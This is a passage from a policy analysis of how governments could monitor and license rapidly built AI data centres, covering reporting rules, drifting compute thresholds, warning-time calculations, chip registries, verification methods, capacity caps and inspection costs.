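The table assumes that companies report as late as the rules allow and that the grid study ends on the day the hall opens. On the possession reading of the 2024 proposal, BIS would learn of a conventional project when fit-out was well under way, and of a six-month project near the start of construction. In both cases it would have three to six months to react.

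A company also can't report a plan until it has made one. Colossus 1 was about the size of the proposed threshold. Work there was visible on 24 April 2024, and 100,000 H100s were in place by 2 September. If the rule had been in force and xAI had already settled its plans, its report would have been due on 15 April, nine days before the work was visible. If xAI had decided a few days after that deadline, its first notice would have been due on 15 July, seven weeks before the chips were in place. With 30 days to answer BIS's questions, it could have sent the details in mid-August or later.

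The EU energy reports always arrive after a data centre opens. One that opens at the end of December reports four and a half months later, while one that opens at the start of January can wait more than 16 months. If builds took six months, a company could open a hall in January and then build two more, one after the other, before it had to report on the first. The delay matters little for a rule about energy efficiency, which needs measurements from a working site, but it makes the reports almost useless as a warning about AI capacity.

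Among the sources of advance warning that do not depend on build time, grid studies give the most notice before a data centre opens. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) describes a proposal from the grid operator PJM to study large loads and new power plants together in a 12-month process. PJM would keep a registry of sites of 50 MW or more and study any increase in their supply. According to PJM's filing, the process should be twice as fast as the present one. It would still take twice as long as a six-month build. PJM expects to take the first applications in late November 2027.

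Developers who don't want to wait can power a new site with their own turbines. NERC's definition covers sites that draw power through equipment connected to the bulk grid, so it would not cover a campus running entirely on its own power plant. Colossus 1 started with very little grid power and would probably not have met NERC's criteria when it opened. This is a serious gap, because the companies in the greatest hurry have the most reason to generate their own power.

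Unlike with a report, a company has to wait for an answer when it applies for a licence. Suppose that BIS takes nine months to decide on a licence for chips and the supplier applies at groundbreaking. A hall that takes 21 months to build would not be delayed, but one that takes six months would stand empty for at least three more. Faster building makes a slow licence decision more likely to delay opening, and gives companies more reason to apply early or press BIS for quicker decisions.

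### How a fixed threshold drifts

When Colossus 1 opened in September 2024, it was the largest known AI site, and its capacity was almost exactly at the proposed threshold of 10^20 operations a second. By the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 had nearly 15 times that capacity. The capacity of the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so a fixed threshold shrinks by the same factor each year relative to it.

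The projections below start from Colossus 2. The slower case uses a ten-month doubling time, close to what Epoch AI's projection for Meta's Hyperion implies.

| Date | Threshold as a share of the largest site, doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 7% | 7% |
| November 2027 | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| November 2028 | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Newer chips also let smaller buildings cross the threshold. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 86 MW of IT capacity, compared with 145 MW for actual H100s, so two 50 MW halls would be enough. Colossus 2 has added about 75 MW a month since it opened. At that rate, it adds another 100,000 H100-equivalents roughly every five weeks, or more than twice between quarterly reports.

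Faster building would add a one-off jump to this drift. If the whole industry cut build times from 21 months to six, and chips and power kept pace, sites would open 15 months earlier. At a ten-month doubling time, the largest site on any given date would then be up to 2.8 times (2^(15/10)) as large as it would otherwise have been, and the threshold would be a correspondingly smaller share of its size.

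The drift is welcome if the threshold is meant to mark an amount of computing power that is dangerous in itself. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is as powerful in 2026 as it was in 2024, and better training methods now let it produce a more capable model. On this view, the rule should cover more sites as more companies acquire that much computing power. Raising the threshold in step with the largest site would exempt clusters that had worried the government two years earlier.

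If the aim is to watch the few companies at the frontier, the same drift could give the regulator too many clusters to oversee. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips around the start of 2026. If the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will reach about 50 million by the start of 2027, enough for at most 500 clusters of the threshold size. By the start of 2028, it would be enough for about 1,600. The real number would be much lower, since many chips are in smaller clusters and the largest sites each hold many times the threshold.

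The work this created would depend on what the regulator did with each report. Under the 2024 proposal, companies rather than sites would have sent the notices, so 15 companies would have sent only 60 routine emails a year, however many clusters they owned. BIS estimated that answering its survey would take the companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Reading detailed answers about hundreds of clusters would be a much larger job. BIS also expected to update the technical thresholds over time, which could have limited the number of companies covered.

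NERC's choice of a 50 MW threshold shows how a regulator can weigh coverage against workload. On Brinckman's figures, raising the threshold to 75 MW would leave out another 4.3 GW, or 6% of the load. The reduction in paperwork would be modest, since that load represents roughly 60 to 85 sites if they are all between the two sizes.

Threshold drift also matters less for the grid. A threshold set in megawatts shrinks only about 2.3-fold a year relative to the largest site. More importantly, a 50 MW site that suddenly disconnects disturbs the local network about as much whether the largest campus uses 1 GW or 10 GW.

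## Designing oversight for capacity that is built quickly

An agency has the most influence over a new AI site before the computers start. To use it, the agency has to notice the project and decide what to do about it in time. Its warning time is what remains of the build time after those two steps:

warning time = build time − time to notice − time to decide.

Suppose that an agency notices a project three months after groundbreaking and takes six months to decide. If the build takes 21 months, the agency has 12 months to act before the site starts running. With a six-month build, the site will already have been running for three months when the decision comes. That is long enough for a cluster of 100,000 H100s working at 40% of its peak speed to complete three training runs of 10^26 operations.

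| Case | Build time | Time to notice | Time to decide | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional build | 21 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Modular build | 14 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Very fast build | 6 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Very fast build, quick decision | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Very fast build, notice 200 days ahead | 6 | −6.6 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Very fast build, both changes | 6 | −6.6 | 1 | 11.6 |

All figures are in months, and a negative time to notice means the agency learns of the project before work starts. If the agency learns of a six-month build early and decides quickly, it has almost as much warning as it had with a conventional build.

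Watching building sites more closely would help less. Colossus 1 had 100,000 chips in place 131 days after work became visible. An agency that spotted the work on the first day and took four months to decide would have had about nine days left.

Draft UK government regulations would require an operator that changes the purpose or capacity of a nuclear facility to declare a preliminary design as soon as it decides to make the change, and the final design at least 200 days before work starts. A similar rule for data centres could slow fast builders down a lot. If xAI had settled its final design just before it began converting the Memphis factory, the first 100,000 chips would have taken 331 days under such a rule instead of 131.

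### Where a licence could apply

A company has to wait for a licence, so a slow agency delays the site rather than overlooking it. The table compares six points at which a government could require a licence. Its timings for permits, power and modules come from industry schedules, because the main verification proposals focus on chips and their use.

| Point | Time before opening | Who has the information | Effect of faster, more automated building |
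|---|---|---|---|
| Land permit | About 33 months in a 21-month build, 18 in a 6-month build | Cities and counties | Less warning |
| Power connection | Often 2–10 years from the first request | Utilities and grid operators | Weaker if developers in a hurry generate their own power |
| Module order | More than 12 months | Makers of modules and switchgear | Stronger, because more of the building passes through factories |
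| Chip delivery | Up to about 3 months | Chipmakers and server assemblers | Little change |
| Switch-on | None | Site operator and utility | Weaker, because fewer workers see the site |
| Large training run | After opening | AI developer and compute provider | Little change |

Land permits come early but often reveal little about the computers or, as with QTS's two new shells near Atlanta, the tenant. Power requests can come even earlier, but most never lead to a data centre. Both work better as early notice to regulators than as triggers for licensing, because an agency that licensed every large shell or power request would spend much of its time on projects that never house AI chips.

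Overseers can learn more from module orders as factories do more of the construction work. But ordinary data centres use many of the same modules as AI data centres, and some developers order equipment before they have chosen a site and store it in a warehouse. Module making is also much less concentrated than chipmaking, because contractors can assemble modules from other companies' parts.

Chip delivery is the best point at which to require a licence. Few companies make advanced logic and memory, so an agency would need information from only a handful of suppliers. A data hall also poses no AI risk until it has chips, however quickly it was built. Delivery comes late in construction, but chipmakers allocate their output well in advance. If they reported these allocations, an agency could see a year ahead which companies would receive large numbers of chips, though not necessarily where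 those companies would install them.

By the time a 1 GW site is ready to switch on, its owner has spent about $38 billion, and any government would find it hard to refuse permission to operate. Licensing individual training runs is closer to the activity that causes concern, and the company renting out the computers already has much of the information needed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that billing and basic technical data probably let these companies distinguish large-scale training from other work and estimate how much computing it used. Without access to a customer's code and data, they cannot check what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Many AI developers also run their own data centres, so a rule would have to treat a company's own use like a customer's.

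Automated construction leaves fewer workers on site who can tell an inspector what is there. But it may also produce better records, because scanning software and robots log what they did and when, and inspectors could ask for those logs.

### What inspectors could verify

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips by how close they are to practical use. The table lists some of them.

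| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, power monitoring, cloud billing records, export controls, reporting under a licence |
| Near term | Chip registries, checks on customers' identities, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research | Chips that count their own operations, proof of how a company trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve |

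The oversight measures that work now mostly depend on access to the site or on honest records. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who do not cooperate. Nobody has published how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training.

Chips that count their own operations would give much better evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started in December 2026, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. Other estimates are shorter. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years, then add it to existing chips.

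The faster compute grows, the sooner new chips will provide most of it. If total compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will provide only 9% of it in two years. But those chips would still be equivalent to tens of millions of H100s, so inspectors could not ignore them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached to the computers, which record network traffic or physical measurements such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so the system would still work if one failed.

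The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but it will probably be possible to get around the technical ones until much more research is done. Automation complicates this plan by weakening the layers that are ready first. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. The researchers treat satellite images only as a supplement.

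Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because one training run can increasingly use several sites. Inspectors could start at once by counting the chips at declared sites and installing cameras to check that none leave. Most of the other methods they consider need years of research. Faster construction would also weaken chip tracking less than the other methods, because a chip's record does not depend on how long its data centre took to build.

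*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into finding existing chips, following new ones and monitoring the use of known ones, then asks how each task changes as the amount of computing that matters gets smaller. Following new chips and monitoring known ones become more expensive but remain feasible, whereas finding undeclared sites eventually becomes intractable.

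Data centres become harder to detect below about 10 MW, which by one estimate is equivalent to 10,000 H100s. A program that classifies buildings from satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it, because small sites look much like other commercial buildings. There are also far more small sites. *Compute at Scale* estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

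The 10 MW limit rests on one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if an owner tries to avoid detection. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which could stop inspectors sooner than technical ones.

The smallest site that satellites can reliably find is about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 1% of Colossus 2, so this limit does not prevent monitoring of today's largest sites. It matters more each year, however, because a 10 MW site is becoming more capable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls about threefold a year. Computing per megawatt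 has also grown about 1.4-fold a year at the largest sites. Together, these trends make a 10 MW site about 4.3 times as capable each year.

### Fixed and indexed thresholds

A threshold can stay fixed, rise with the largest sites or fall as training becomes more efficient. In the projections below, which start from 100,000 H100-equivalents, the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year.

| November | Fixed | Rising with the largest site | Falling with training efficiency |
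|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2027 | 100,000 | 330,000 | 33,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 1.1 million | 11,000 |
| 2029 | 100,000 | 3.6 million | 3,700 |

By November 2028, the world would have enough chips for at most 420 clusters at the rising threshold, 4,600 at the fixed one and 41,000 at the falling one. The falling threshold would be almost down to the size below which inspectors struggle to find undeclared sites.

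Experts disagree even about whether thresholds should rise or fall. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's training threshold tenfold and review it regularly, whereas Scher and colleagues argue that the size above which clusters are monitored would have to fall threefold a year to give the same protection. The choice depends on whether the aim is to monitor the frontier or to cover every dangerous cluster.

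A government could use both a fixed threshold and one that moves with the frontier. It would register every cluster above a low, fixed size, which is cheap, and require a licence only for those near the frontier. But if the licence threshold were indexed to the single largest site, a company that doubled the record in a few months would also double the amount that its competitors could build without a licence. An average of the ten largest sites would be steadier.

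### Advance reports and chip registries

Nuclear inspectors combine several kinds of report. A guide from the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, describes design questionnaires for each facility, advance notice of imports and exports of nuclear material, and quarterly reports on exports of certain equipment. Many countries also update a broader declaration once a year. Governments have 72 hours to report unusual events, such as a possible loss of material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) lists providing design information early among the steps that had helped make fuller reporting routine.

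An oversight agency could require a design report before groundbreaking, notice of chip shipments, and an urgent report if chips go missing. Many design reports would be for data centres that never open, as many power requests are now, so the agency could ask for little detail at first and more once the developer has ordered equipment.

Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty with a detailed chip registry. They want governments to halt work towards superintelligence, so their rules are far stricter than a licensing system would need. Countries would have 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. After that, they would update the register at least every 90 days. Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and an international body would have to approve each move.

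The 90-day updates alone would be too slow for the fastest-growing sites. Requiring approval for each move solves this, because the chips stay where they are until the oversight body responds.

A registry would start with gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures from 2025 showing that researchers could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a company. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for, ten times the number in the first Colossus. If the registry then tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would have to search for old ones only once.

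Checking the locations of registered chips could be inexpensive. In one method, a server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method would still need chips that keep their identifying keys secure.

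### Standing approval for standard designs

Developers increasingly reuse the same hall design, as QTS does with its 60 MW halls. An agency could approve such a design once, including its power meters, camera positions and access for inspectors. For each new site, the agency would check only the location, owner and main customers. If this cut the decision from six months to one, the warning time in a six-month build would rise from minus three months to plus two months.

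The closest precedent again comes from nuclear inspection. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA publishes guidelines for designing facilities that are easy to inspect, and that such designs also reduce the cost of compliance. Factories could install monitoring equipment in every data-centre module, which would be cheaper than adding it to finished buildings.

Regulators can't tell from a standard building design what the owner will run there, so after approving the design they would still have to check the chips and how they are used. Designs also change with each generation of chips, so if updating an approval took a long time, large companies with several approved designs would have an advantage over new companies.

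### Caps on capacity or growth

An agency that sets a cap does not have to judge each project. Grid operators already use caps for their own reasons, as in Alberta's temporary limit of 1.2 GW on new connections. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow limits on yearly chip production, set high enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth for approved uses.

The world should have about 50 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity at the start of 2027, after adding about 35 million during 2026. If chips last five years, replacing them takes 10 million a year, and letting the total grow by 10% a year takes another 5 million. Capping chip production at that combined 15 million would cut it to less than half its 2026 level. Building data centres faster could not get around the cap, because the extra halls would have no chips.

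The production limit is meant to preserve breakout time, the time a country would need to build a dangerous AI system after abandoning the agreement. A country without chips would first need a chip factory, which takes four to five years, so building data halls faster would hardly help it. A country with a large stock of spare chips would need only buildings and power, so cutting build time from 21 months to six would shorten its breakout time by 15 months. Faster construction therefore makes it more important for a cap to cover stored chips as well as new ones.

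A cap on growth is less restrictive than a fixed total, but either would sacrifice large benefits if AI turned out to be safer than supporters of the limits feared. Someone would also have to divide the permitted chips among companies and countries. Allocating them in proportion to current holdings would favour today's leaders, while an auction would favour the richest buyers.

### Cost, secrecy, delay and rivals

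Inspection is affordable at large sites. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. *Compute at Scale* estimates that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, so two inspectors at each would require 670 to 2,650 people. At $200,000 each, they would cost at most $530 million a year, about 1.4% of the price of a single 1 GW site. Covering sites down to 0.1 MW would take 20,000 to 60,000 inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose avoiding much of that cost by moving small clusters into larger monitored buildings, where the clusters' owners could use them remotely.

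Companies worry that inspectors would leak trade secrets, and governments have similar concerns about military computers. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that both sides have examined and that analyse data confidentially. The draft treaty allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. These measures only reduce the problem because, as Ansari points out, complete privacy and complete verification conflict. A registry or remote off-switch would also give power to whoever controlled it, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

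Licensing delays are expensive once a company has its chips. If a finished 50 MW hall waits three months for a licence, its chips lose about $75 million in value. A company could avoid most of this loss by applying before groundbreaking or by having the chips delivered later. The draft treaty also presumes approval for chip transfers within and between member countries, which should speed up routine decisions.

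Countries that stay out are a harder problem. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work may move to places with weaker oversight, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making access to the newest chips depend on accepting oversight. This is a strong incentive while chips are scarce. Huawei's slow progress at Horinger suggests that putting up buildings is not enough without good chips.

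The incentive will weaken if more countries learn to make advanced chips. Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls encourage a rival to develop its own industry sooner. Ansari also warns that developing and spreading on-chip controls may take about as long as today's concentration of chipmaking lasts, which is a reason to start with registries and inspections.

### Compute as a measure of risk

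Regulators base thresholds on compute because they can measure it and because large amounts of it require expensive, visible equipment. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) adds that companies can estimate training compute before they start and regulators can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies. Tests of what a model can do measure risk more directly, but they can't be run until the model exists.

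Compute is only a rough guide to danger, since small models can be dangerous too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold divides companies into two groups. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore use a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it. This seems right for large data centres. Few would fall below the threshold, and the closer scrutiny could include safety tests.

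Existing thresholds also leave out inference, the computing a model uses when it answers questions or carries out tasks. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the main training thresholds and found that none places a duty on inference, although more of it can make a model more capable. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a combined score:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute).

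If training and inference are weighted equally, ten times more of either raises the score by the same amount. The paper calls this measure imperfect, and regulators would have to choose the weights. A threshold on a site's total computing capacity is simpler and covers both uses, since the same chips can do either. But it would also cover sites that do no dangerous training or inference, so inspectors would still need to know what the chips are being used for.

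Efficiency gains are the most serious long-term objection. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 100,000 H100s would have to fall to a single H100 in about ten and a half years. Scher and colleagues propose slowing this by restricting research into better training methods, although they accept that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Without them, they expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor those computers.
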